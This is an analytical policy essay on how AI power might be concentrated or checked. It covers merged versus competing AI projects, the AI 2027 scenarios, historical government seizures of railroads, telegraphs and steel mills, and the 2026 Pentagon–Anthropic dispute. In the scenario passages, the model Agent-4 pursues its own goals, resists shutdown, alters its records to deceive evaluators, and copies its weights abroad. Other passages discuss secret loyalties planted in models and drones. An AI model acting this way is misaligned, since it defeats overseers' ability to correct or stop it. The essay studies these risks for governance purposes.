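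More companies also means more company heads who might attempt a coup. If each of five companies had a 2% chance of being run by someone who would attempt one given the opportunity, the chance that at least one was run by such a person would be almost 10%. But each company head would have less power than the head of a single project, and would have four competitors with a reason to object. A president looking for help would still need only one willing company if its AI was good enough and the others did nothing.

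Whether rivals could detect a secret loyalty in each other's models depends mainly on how close they are in ability. If three rivals inspect a model and each has an independent 40% chance of finding the loyalty, all three miss it 22% of the time. If the model's developer is so far ahead that each rival's chance is only 5%, all three miss it 86% of the time. Both figures are too low if the rivals use the same detection methods, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. Rivals also have a commercial motive for accusing one another, so a government would need some way to check their findings.

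Forethought also warns that a small group could keep an exclusive capability even after sharing a model, if getting the best results from the model took more computing power than anyone else had. Separate companies can check one another only if each has its own accelerators as well as its own AI.

### One merged project or several companies

A government worried about these dangers might decide to combine all advanced AI development into a single project that it could monitor. A US congressional commission has already called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, concludes with great uncertainty that such centralisation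 would probably be harmful on balance.

Competing companies may neglect safety to release first, and a merger would end that race. Forethought answers that teams inside one project can race too, that regulation could restrain separate companies, and that competitors have reasons to expose each other's failures and to sell safer products. A merger would therefore add little if regulation worked well. Forethought admits that good regulation is hard, and the case for a merger is stronger if one expects regulation to be worse.

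Supporters also hope that pooled compute would increase the American lead over China, giving the United States time to pause if a model looked dangerous. But China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. In another invented example, if pooling brought American AGI forward by four months and the Chinese response brought China's forward by three, a six-month lead would grow only to seven. Bureaucracy might use up the extra month. China could also blockade Taiwan to cut off new chips, and it would be politically hard to stop a project founded to beat China.

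Forethought worries mainly that merging AI projects would concentrate power. A merged project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose misconduct, and no commercial reason to let anyone else use its best models. It would also be closer to the president, who can give one project far more attention than each of five. Defenders of a merger can reply that the government could build in protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought answers that these protections would only be policy, which the project could abandon once it was powerful enough, whereas a private company that stops selling good products loses its customers to another.

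A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also attract more determined attacks, possibly before those defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it might have more staff and buildings to guard. A government could instead protect several companies without merging them, or require them to meet a high security standard. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably make theft harder for weaker groups but might not stop China, which would have more reason to try.

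The verdict on a merger depends heavily on how one ranks the dangers. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher could accept the rest of their argument and still favour a merger, if it made a timely pause easier. The researchers would also change their minds if only a merged project could be made secure, or if somebody designed checks that such a project could not ignore.

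Some people think the debate is pointless because AGI development will end up in one project anyway. They expect that only one company will be able to afford it, or that self-improving AI will give the leader an unbeatable advantage. On cost, Forethought replies that two companies can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training cost $100 billion and total revenue were $250 billion, two companies with equal shares would each make $25 billion. To keep a leader from pulling away, a government could make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. But this would also put powerful models on more servers, from which others could steal them.

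If a merger happened anyway, its internal rules would matter a great deal. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how a government project could avoid disaster, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise development. She wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run through a designated contact. A saboteur could abuse this power, so she would require senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. Before restarting, the technical team would have to make an evidence-based case for safety to a civilian board of experts. Congress would give this board binding authority over whether the project could train larger models and use them internally.

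The president could also order a halt, but the designated person inside the data centres would have to carry it out, because Hastings-Woodhouse proposes cutting the centres off from outside networks to keep intruders out. That employee could therefore block a lawful shutdown, even though the government would direct the whole project. The same isolation would also stop an intruder who had stolen the president's password.

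Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge only technical safety and would have no say in how the government used the AI. It could properly approve a system that followed orders reliably, even if the president then used it against the opposition. She leaves power concentration outside her scope but calls for a plan against a coup within the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The military could intervene only if it could act without the project's AI. In one of Forethought's stories it cannot, because the head of a merged project has planted secret loyalties in the army's drones, tanks and communications, and the generals are unable to stop his robots from surrounding the White House.

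### Keeping development in companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, sell shares around the world, and be made hard for any government to seize. Each company's home government would still regulate it and could halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom hopes this would give a company and its home government each enough power to block the other.

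Legal promises alone might not stop a government from seizing an immensely profitable company, so one proposal adds physical obstacles. The company could place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the home government broke its promise. It could also equip its data centres with a shared kill switch. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages, and the data centres would run only while they received messages from at least N countries. With nine countries and N set at four, the data centres would keep running if five countries stopped sending messages but would shut down if six did. No country could shut them down alone, but any six could deny their use to a government that had seized them.

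This would let other countries stop a holder's machines but not direct them. It would protect against a government that wanted to use the machines, but not against one that only wanted them stopped. Six of the nine countries could also threaten a shutdown for reasons unrelated to property rights. A government that urgently had to stop a dangerous model could have trouble reaching copies in foreign data centres.

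Bostrom expects critics to say that a public project would be fairer than a company. He answers with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Shares in the world's companies have a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake in it, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would have none. This comparison equates shares with votes. A poor American who owns no shares can still vote against the president, while special share classes could leave the founders in control of a company with millions of small investors.

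Another objection is that China would still build its own AGI. Bostrom agrees that it probably would, but expects its leaders and wealthy citizens to feel less urgency if they owned part of the American effort than if a US government project shut them out. He responds to the complaint that regulation is too slow to keep up with AI by suggesting that officials could meet the company regularly, work inside it or form an official partnership with it. A closer partnership, however, would make the company less independent and less able to act as a check on the government.

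Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several. If there were one, the government might help it by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips and letting it buy those competitors. This would eliminate most of the independent developers that Forethought relies on, even though the surviving project would remain private. Wide share ownership would do little to help detect a secret loyalty, because auditors need comparable AI and access to the training process to do so.

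### Two imagined mergers

Scenarios put such arguments in chronological order, which makes it easier to see whether a government would act in time. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues imagine month by month how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027, with two possible endings. They wrote each period as a continuation of the one before, then scrapped the result and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but not their median forecast, and thought progress that year could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

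In a tabletop exercise, people play roles such as president, company head or foreign leader, and an organiser decides what follows from their moves. The count of 25 exercises does not show how often a player in the president's role took over a company, or how often the company refused. Exercises are good for finding moves that a single author would have missed, but worse for testing how quickly an order takes effect, because the organiser usually decides this. If the organiser assumes that a company hands over its servers in a week, the players will plan on that basis.

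In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. China merges its AI developers first. By mid-2026, a collective led by the company DeepCent has almost half of China's AI compute. The story gives China 12% of the world's AI compute, so the collective has about 6%. The collective's share alone is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025, so the story probably gives China a stronger start than it had.

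American officials later plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' data centres. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4, its most capable model, is working towards its own goals, and shuts it down. The shutdown slows OpenBrain, but the other companies' compute helps it stay ahead of China while it trains successors whose reasoning people can follow. A joint committee of company leaders and officials controls these successors. The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace, in which China's AI secretly betrays its government.

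The ending prevents a dangerous AI from taking over but leaves a small committee in control of the most capable systems. Its members have to restrain one another because no rival company has enough compute left to restrain them. Forethought worries most about this outcome of a merger, though the story treats the committee's victory as the more hopeful ending.

At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers together used only about 30% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, so merging them would not have given one company half. To reach 50%, a president would also have had to take accelerators used for advertising, by smaller developers or by foreign customers. The owners of those accelerators would have had more to lose, and the government would have had a weaker argument that it needed them for defence.

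A variation on the story, written in 2026 with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changes two main assumptions. In this version, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The variation also assumes that safe AI is slightly easier to build and that the US government is somewhat more competent.

In one scenario, Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's security, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. Copies of it in China then ally with DeepCent's model. After a whistleblower reveals doubts about Agent-4, Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the president orders Elaris's model and Agent-4 to examine each other for hidden goals. Elaris's model correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on its rival, so the human experts find the results ambiguous.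 The exercise still gives the president enough reason to order OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4, but the order doesn't cover the copies in China. Before DeepCent freezes those, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world.

The president uses the DPA only afterwards, in early November, to have most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris. The order works, and Elaris runs more than 300,000 automated researchers and spends a fifth of its compute on keeping AI safe, under a new committee of officials and company leaders. But about a month earlier, when the theft succeeded, the government lost the ability to stop Agent-4 everywhere, and it still doesn't know this. The merger improves the government's bargaining position but doesn't restore its control. The story ends with a treaty, enforced by a powerful new AI, that gives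 Agent-4 a share of the resources of space.

Much of the difference between the two outcomes comes from a few assumptions:

| Assumption | AI 2027, slowdown ending | 2026 variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between American companies | Competitors trail by months | Two rivals trail by about a month |
| Agent-4's response to a shutdown | It does not escape | It has allies and copies abroad |
| Company that receives the compute | The leader | A rival whose model seems safer |
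| Response of the companies that lose compute | They give it up in time | OpenBrain gives it up in time |
| Safe successors | OpenBrain builds them within months | Elaris already has a promising model |
| Control after the merger | A joint committee | A joint committee |

A detailed story can seem more likely than its parts. If each of these six assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only 26% of the time. A merger might also succeed by a route neither story describes, so 26% is not its overall chance of success. But the low figure is a reason to trust the separate mechanisms more than the endings. For instance, the variation gives a clear reason to search for stolen copies before announcing a shutdown, whether or not its treaty is plausible.

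In both stories, companies lose very valuable computing power on a president's order, and the machines soon do useful work for somebody else. Neither story describes a delay caused by a long court case, a mass resignation or a foreign government that refuses to release servers on its territory. Yet a delay of even two months would use up all of OpenBrain's lead in the variation, and much of its lead in AI 2027 if its closest competitor was only three months behind.

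## Past takeovers of private networks and refusals by private holders

American presidents have taken over private networks, much as the fictional president does in *AI 2027*. The government took over the railroads in 1917 and later the telephone and telegraph lines, and the companies' own staff kept both running. Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 but lost control of them within two months. More recently, Ukraine depended on SpaceX and Russia on the Wagner group, and both private holders refused to do what the governments wanted. These cases help explain how a takeover or a refusal works, but they don't show how often either succeeds, because people remember them for being dramatic and nobody has counted the less dramatic ones.

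### Railroads, 1917 to 1920

According to McAdoo (1918), *Report to the President*, 2,905 companies owned or controlled almost 400,000 miles of American railroad track at the end of 1916 and employed 1.7 million people. William McAdoo was Woodrow Wilson's Treasury secretary and son-in-law, and Wilson put him in charge of the railroads as director general.

The companies had first tried to coordinate war traffic voluntarily, through a committee of executives. In a statement reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), Wilson praised the committee's zeal and explained why it had failed. Running the railroads as one system meant moving earnings from some companies to others, and the committee had no power to compensate those that lost earnings. Several railroads had followed its orders at a loss. Traffic jammed in the East, where McAdoo counted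 180,000 more loaded freight cars than normal when he took over.

A year before the crisis, Congress had given the president the power to take over transport systems in wartime. Wilson (1917) used it in a proclamation of 26 December to take possession of the railroads for the federal government at noon on 28 December. He told directors, officers and employees to carry on as usual, in the names of their companies, until McAdoo ordered otherwise. McAdoo's orders would override those of the existing regulators.

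The railroads' owners were to receive a yearly payment equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government would keep any surplus. The companies could continue to pay dividends. Negotiating the contract took far longer than taking over the railroads. In September 1918, eight months after the takeover, McAdoo could report only that the two sides were close to agreement.

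He soon worried about divided loyalties, because he had split the network into seven regions and given the senior posts to experienced railroad managers. He first told them to suspend their dedication to their own companies, as Financial History (2024) recounts. Later he decided this was not enough and, quoting the line that "no man can serve two masters", made them resign any post they held in a railroad corporation. Many executives joined the government on those terms. Others stayed with their corporations, which now looked after shareholders and creditors but no longer ran trains.

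McAdoo therefore kept most of the managers but changed whom they worked for. The companies had employed 2,325 officers at salaries of $5,000 or more, and his table shows 2,061 under federal control (his text gives 1,925). By September 1918 he could report that the backlog in the East was gone. But he was judging his own work, and the severe winter he partly blamed for the backlog had ended.

Congress had also promised to return the railroads to their owners within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*, and the owners got them back on 1 March 1920. The owners had little reason to resist, because they had a guaranteed income and a legal promise that they would get their property back.

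### Telephones, telegraphs and cables, 1918 and 1919

The government took over the telephone and telegraph lines next, though officials gave somewhat different reasons for doing so. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) reprints their testimony to Congress. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, said that taking the lines was not yet a military necessity but might become one at any minute. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted permanent government control. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had argued for years that the telephone and telegraph belonged in the postal service, but he told the committee that nobody should use the war to impose a pet policy. Congress granted the power only for the duration of the war, and Wilson assigned control to Burleson, who took possession on 1 August 1918.

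The largest holder was the Bell System, made up of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its local companies. Burleson's Wire Control Board had too much work to supervise it closely. A second board, which was supposed to operate the lines, consisted of officers of the communications companies. The Federal Communications Commission concluded that Bell's own officers kept control in practice throughout and got almost every important thing they asked for.

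The government had promised to cover all of Bell's expenses, including dividends, on terms that AT&T had proposed. When costs rose, Burleson had to accept a growing deficit or charge customers more. On the advice of company officials, he raised long-distance rates in December 1918 and local rates the following March. Bell had been fighting for such increases state by state before the government took control. Several states went to court to stop the increases, and AT&T lent the Post Office a lawyer to help defend them. AT&T's general counsel directed the case that reached the Supreme Court from the background, while government lawyers appeared in court. The government won on 2 June 1919.

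AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, was by then campaigning to get the lines back and keep the higher rates. Bell regained its network on 1 August, and the higher rates could stay in force for up to four more months unless state authorities changed them sooner. The government had run up a deficit of more than $9 million.

The commission's staff, then investigating AT&T, blamed the contract and the way the government had organised control, and found no evidence that official inefficiency was the cause. Burleson blamed injunctions in eighteen states, which had stopped him collecting the new rates. Both explanations may be right. Either way, the government had legal possession and all of the financial risk, while the holder's officers made the decisions. Only possession mattered in law. The US Supreme Court (1921) held that a telegraph company was not liable for a telegram that arrived late, because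 the government had exclusive control of the lines, even though the company's staff had kept working them.

A smaller group of companies led by Clarence Mackay, including Postal Telegraph on land and Commercial Cable under the sea, did resist. Burleson took over the marine cables in November 1918, five days after the armistice, and Commercial Cable sued, arguing that the takeover no longer had anything to do with the war. Burleson asked Commercial Cable's vice president, George Ward, to manage all the cables jointly, but Ward declined.

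Burleson then gave the post to Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, Commercial's main competitor. According to *Carlton Heads Cable Systems*, a newspaper report of December 1918, Burleson also barred Mackay, Ward and their colleague William Cook from any part in running the cables. Carlton did not want to manage the details of a system that might soon compete with his own again, so he asked Commercial to choose one of its officials to supervise its stations. The company named its traffic manager, under protest.

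In March 1919 Burleson did the same on land, removing Mackay, two other officers and the board of trustees from the operation of Postal Telegraph and appointing the head of a Kansas City company in their place. He said the officers had not followed instructions since the department refused them the compensation they wanted (International News Service, 1919). Mackay also objected when Burleson raised telegraph rates by about a fifth that month, saying his company could charge a fifth less and still make a profit.

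Mackay's companies spent months under a competitor's direction, and his lawsuit over the cables never settled whether this was lawful. The Supreme Court heard the case in March and disposed of it in June without deciding that question, because the government had already returned the cables. Ballotpedia's *Commercial Cable Company v. Burleson et al. (1919)* classes the decision under mootness.

### The steel mills, 1952

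In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before steelworkers were due to strike over wages. Sawyer appointed the steel companies' presidents as operating managers for the government and told them to keep production going.

Truman had used the same method on the railroads. *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, one of his earlier seizure orders, required the government to let company managers continue "to the maximum degree possible". Daily work in the steel mills also changed very little. The steel companies obeyed the steel seizure order but immediately sued, so Truman was relying on people who were trying to take the mills back from him.

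At the end of April a district judge ruled against the seizure. An appeals court suspended his ruling, and the Supreme Court took the case. While it deliberated, it forbade the government to change wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. That removed most of what Truman could have gained from holding the mills, because the dispute was about wages. On 2 June the court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman the power to seize the mills. He returned them at once. The workers struck for 53 days and settled on roughly the terms their union had proposed four months earlier.

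Lawyers now remember the case mainly for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and described three situations that later courts have used as the standard test.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | Greatest: his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate | The takeovers of 1917 and 1918 |
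| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain: he has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | An order on a subject that no statute covers |
| Expressed or implied a contrary wish | Weakest: his own powers minus those of Congress over the matter | The steel seizure |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had provided other procedures, including one in the Defense Production Act, and Truman had followed none of them. Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes in 1947, and had decided against it. The wording of a statute can therefore matter more to a seizure of data centres than the size of the emergency. A president is in the strongest position when invoking a law that covers such a seizure, but if he stretches a law written for another purpose, a court may read its limits as a prohibition.

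Truman could have defied the ruling only if the steel companies' managers had kept working for him after the Supreme Court said they did not have to, and he did not try. Everyone could tell from the judgment which side the others would take, as they could from the Japanese emperor's order in 1936.

The courts took 55 days to undo the seizure of the steel mills. That was quick enough, because the mills made the same product for the same customers under either owner. An agent fleet under new control could do a great deal of harm in 55 days, and a court order cannot undo that harm.

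### Starlink and the coast of Crimea, 2022

In February 2022 SpaceX activated Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine, where Russia's invasion had damaged or destroyed other networks. The Ukrainian army came to depend on it. Ukrainians had the terminals, but SpaceX ran the satellites and the software that determined where a terminal could connect.

That September, Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones were steered through Starlink and lost their connection near the coast. Coverage had never been active near Crimea, but the Ukrainians thought it was. When they found out, they asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to turn it on, and he refused because he feared a wider war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage during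 the attack. Isaacson corrected this within days of the first published extracts. He had thought Musk set the policy of not providing coverage near Crimea that night, when Musk had only restated it. SpaceX disputes separate press reports that Musk had coverage cut over part of the Kherson region during the same autumn.

In the Crimean case, Musk declined to extend a service, which is milder than cutting one off, but the drones still failed. He did not have to do anything because the limit was already in the software. Ukraine learned where the limit was only in the middle of an operation. A government that plans to rely on a company's machines in an emergency would benefit from finding out beforehand what they are set up not to do.

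Ukraine could make requests of SpaceX but had no authority over it. The United States did, and Musk later said he would have turned the coverage on if the American president had ordered him to. No president gave that order, so his claim was never tested. Ukraine could not switch suppliers either, since no other company had a network with similar coverage and enough cheap terminals. Early in 2023 SpaceX went further and restricted the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

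The American government responded by buying more control. By June 2023 the Defense Department was paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract, and Musk said that the government would own Starshield, a separate military version. A paid supplier can still dispute how its product is used, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. But a contract gives a central authority a promise it can try to enforce in court, which Ukraine never had.

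### The Wagner mutiny, 2023

The Wagner group was a private army led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman. It had perhaps 50,000 fighters in Ukraine at the end of 2022, many of them recruited from prisons. The Russian state supplied its ammunition and, by President Vladimir Putin's account, paid it about 86 billion roubles in the year to May 2023. But the fighters took orders from Wagner's commanders.

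Prigozhin had been quarrelling with the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, for months. Early in 2023 he lost access to the prisons, his main source of recruits. On 10 June the ministry ordered members of all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Fighters who signed would answer to the ministry, so Prigozhin stood to lose his army without a battle. He refused, and Putin publicly backed the ministry.

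On 23 June, a week before the deadline, Prigozhin accused the ministry of shelling his camps, which it denied, and sent his men into Russia. They occupied a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed, and a column drove towards Moscow. Estimates of the force range from 8,000 to 25,000 men. Russian aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot several of them down. But most army units along the route waited, neither joining the column nor fighting it, which is the kind of disloyalty Paine describes. After about 23 hours Prigozhin accepted a deal arranged by the president of Belarus and turned his men around.

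Prigozhin said afterwards that he had marched to prevent the destruction of Wagner, which would have ceased to exist on 1 July. He had reason to stress this motive, since it was more respectable than wanting to overthrow the government, and the personal feud clearly mattered too. But the timing supports his account, because his bargaining power was shrinking every day and the order set the date when it would run out.

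In the end, the government got most of what it had ordered. Over the summer the defence ministry collected Wagner's heavy weapons, and fighters signed contracts, went home or moved to Belarus. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, two months after the mutiny began. What remained of Wagner in Russia later became part of the National Guard.

### Staff, substitutes and deadlines

| Case | Did the centre need the holder's staff? | Could it replace the holder? | Did tighter control provoke a break? |
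|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Yes, nearly all of them | Yes, by hiring its managers | No |
| Bell System | Yes, including the top officers | It never tried | No |
| Mackay's companies | Yes, below the top | Yes, with executives from other companies | A lawsuit and obstruction, but no split |
| Steel | Yes | Not quickly | A lawsuit, which the companies won |
| Starlink | Yes | No | No, SpaceX refused a request |
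| Wagner | Less by June 2023 | Yes, at a cost | Yes |

Every centre on the list needed people who already knew how to run the machines, but it usually needed the people at the top much less. Burleson removed Mackay in a day because many other executives understood telegraphs, although even Carlton wanted one of Commercial's own men to look after its stations. Officials who took over an AI company might likewise find a competent chief executive at a rival, but they would have more trouble replacing the engineers who run its agents.

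A centre's ability to replace a holder also depends on when it tries. Wagner was hard to replace while it was fighting for Bakhmut, but it had handed its positions there to the regular army by early June 2023, days before the order about contracts. As Ukraine came to depend more on Starlink, SpaceX became freer to refuse. A government that depends more on one AI supplier each year is in the same position as Ukraine, unless it keeps a second supplier ready to use.

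McAdoo tightened control about as sharply as the Russian ministry did, since he too made people choose whom to work for, but no railroad executive rebelled. The executives had no soldiers, but they also had good jobs whichever side they chose, and their shareholders had an income and a promise that the railroads would be returned. Prigozhin would have kept nothing that he valued. Mackay's position was somewhere in between. He disliked the price and distrusted the man in charge, but he could go to court and could expect to get his company back. These cases suggest that a central authority lowers the risk of a break by compensating the losers properly and giving them a credible way to regain what they lost. It raises the risk by announcing a deadline that it cannot yet enforce. Three weeks' notice, for example, would give an AI company ample time to copy its model weights abroad.

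That advice rests on only six cases. Only one ended in an armed break, in a country where no court could have restrained the government. Four come from the United States, where both sides expected to obey the courts. All six took place during a war or just after one, when a company loses more public sympathy by refusing the government. Other explanations also fit these cases. For example, the railroads may have submitted mainly because they were congested and short of money, and would have welcomed almost any rescue.

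The bigger difference is that none of these holders had workers that anyone could copy or switch off remotely. Starlink came closest, since SpaceX could disable terminals remotely, but it could not turn them into soldiers for someone else. A government that had its own compute and obtained an AI company's weights could run the company's agents without most of the company's staff, so it would not need the cooperation that Wilson and Truman had to buy or order. But a company that surrendered its model could run a copy elsewhere that same evening, whereas a railroad whose manager joined McAdoo's administration in 1918 had to do without him.

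## Government orders to AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the American government tried to control AI companies through purchasing rules, an export order, threats and a voluntary agreement, most of them aimed at Anthropic. It did not take possession of anything, unlike Wilson and Truman, who took possession of railroads, telephone lines and steel mills. In February Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, which then began removing the company's products. In June Anthropic obeyed the export order within a day, and two of its models went offline for every customer.

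### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the first dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. Claude Gov's rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

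In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

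Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to buy, even though using the Act would imply that the government could not do without it.

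Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

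That sentence was potentially the most powerful part of the episode. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had taken Hegseth literally, they would have had to stop renting accelerators to Anthropic, which could then hardly have kept its models running. A central authority can punish an AI company this way without touching any machines, provided the machines' owners obey. Amazon and Google did not cut Anthropic off, and Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no legal power to order such a boycott.

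Federal agencies, by contrast, obeyed almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These decisions concerned the agencies' own computers, so their own staff could carry them out. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. Anthropic's competitors did not join its refusal, so the Pentagon had other suppliers and did not face joint opposition from AI companies.

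### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never issued the DPA order, so no court has decided whether the law would have allowed it. The Associated Press reported that by 26 February a Pentagon spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and make the designation.

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 with seven titles, of which three remain.

| Title | What it lets the president do | Possible use with AI companies |
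|---|---|---|
| I | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them before others; allocate materials, services and facilities | Put a defence customer first in the queue for a cloud operator's accelerators |
| III | Use loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production | Help pay for chip factories or data centres |
| VII | Demand information from industry; approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust law | Make developers report training runs; let rivals plan a joint halt |

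Presidents have used their powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA) widely, including for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and for baby formula in 2022. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the act to order AI developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Donald Trump revoked that order in 2025. Title VII of the act also protects a company from liability for damages if it breaks other contracts to comply with a DPA order. This reduces the financial risk of complying, since a cloud operator that put a government order ahead of an ordinary customer's work would have a defence if the customer sued.

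Title I suits compute well. A president could tell a company that runs data centres to serve a military customer first, much as earlier presidents did with factories, but this would not transfer ownership. The 1950 act also let presidents requisition property under Title II, which expired in 1953. In *AI 2027* and its 2026 variation, a president uses the DPA to hand over or force the sale of whole data centres. The surviving titles do not clearly authorise that, and since *Youngstown* a court might treat the lapse of Title II as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have that power.

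It is much less clear whether Title I covers a model's design. Hegseth's threat could have meant that he would order Anthropic either to supply the existing Claude Gov without its two contractual limits or to train a new version that would do what the existing one refuses to do.

An order for the existing model comes closer to what Title I normally covers, because Anthropic already made the product and had sold it to the Pentagon. The rules that implement Title I let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have answered that the policy had nothing to do with price or delivery, and that Congress had given the president broad power over the conditions on which companies supply the military.

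The same rules let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. A version of Claude trained without its limits would be a new product, one that Anthropic considers unsafe. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the DPA to make a company produce something it thought unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a lawsuit if neither side backed down.

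Even if the government had won such a lawsuit, it would have needed Anthropic's engineers to do the retraining. A reluctant team could deliver a poor model and blame the difficulty of the task, and officials with less expertise would struggle to prove otherwise. The penalty for wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, but its executives would take the prison term more seriously.

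Congress also has to renew the DPA periodically. The next deadline after the February dispute was 30 September 2026, so any order after that date depends on a renewal.

### The designation in two courts

The Pentagon based its designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
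| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
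| Result | A permanent injunction | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts |

The early rulings differed mainly in how the judges weighed the two sides' interests. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Judge Lin criticised the Pentagon in a 43-page ruling. In a four-page ruling, the appeals judges said that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

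In August Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which Congress wrote with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

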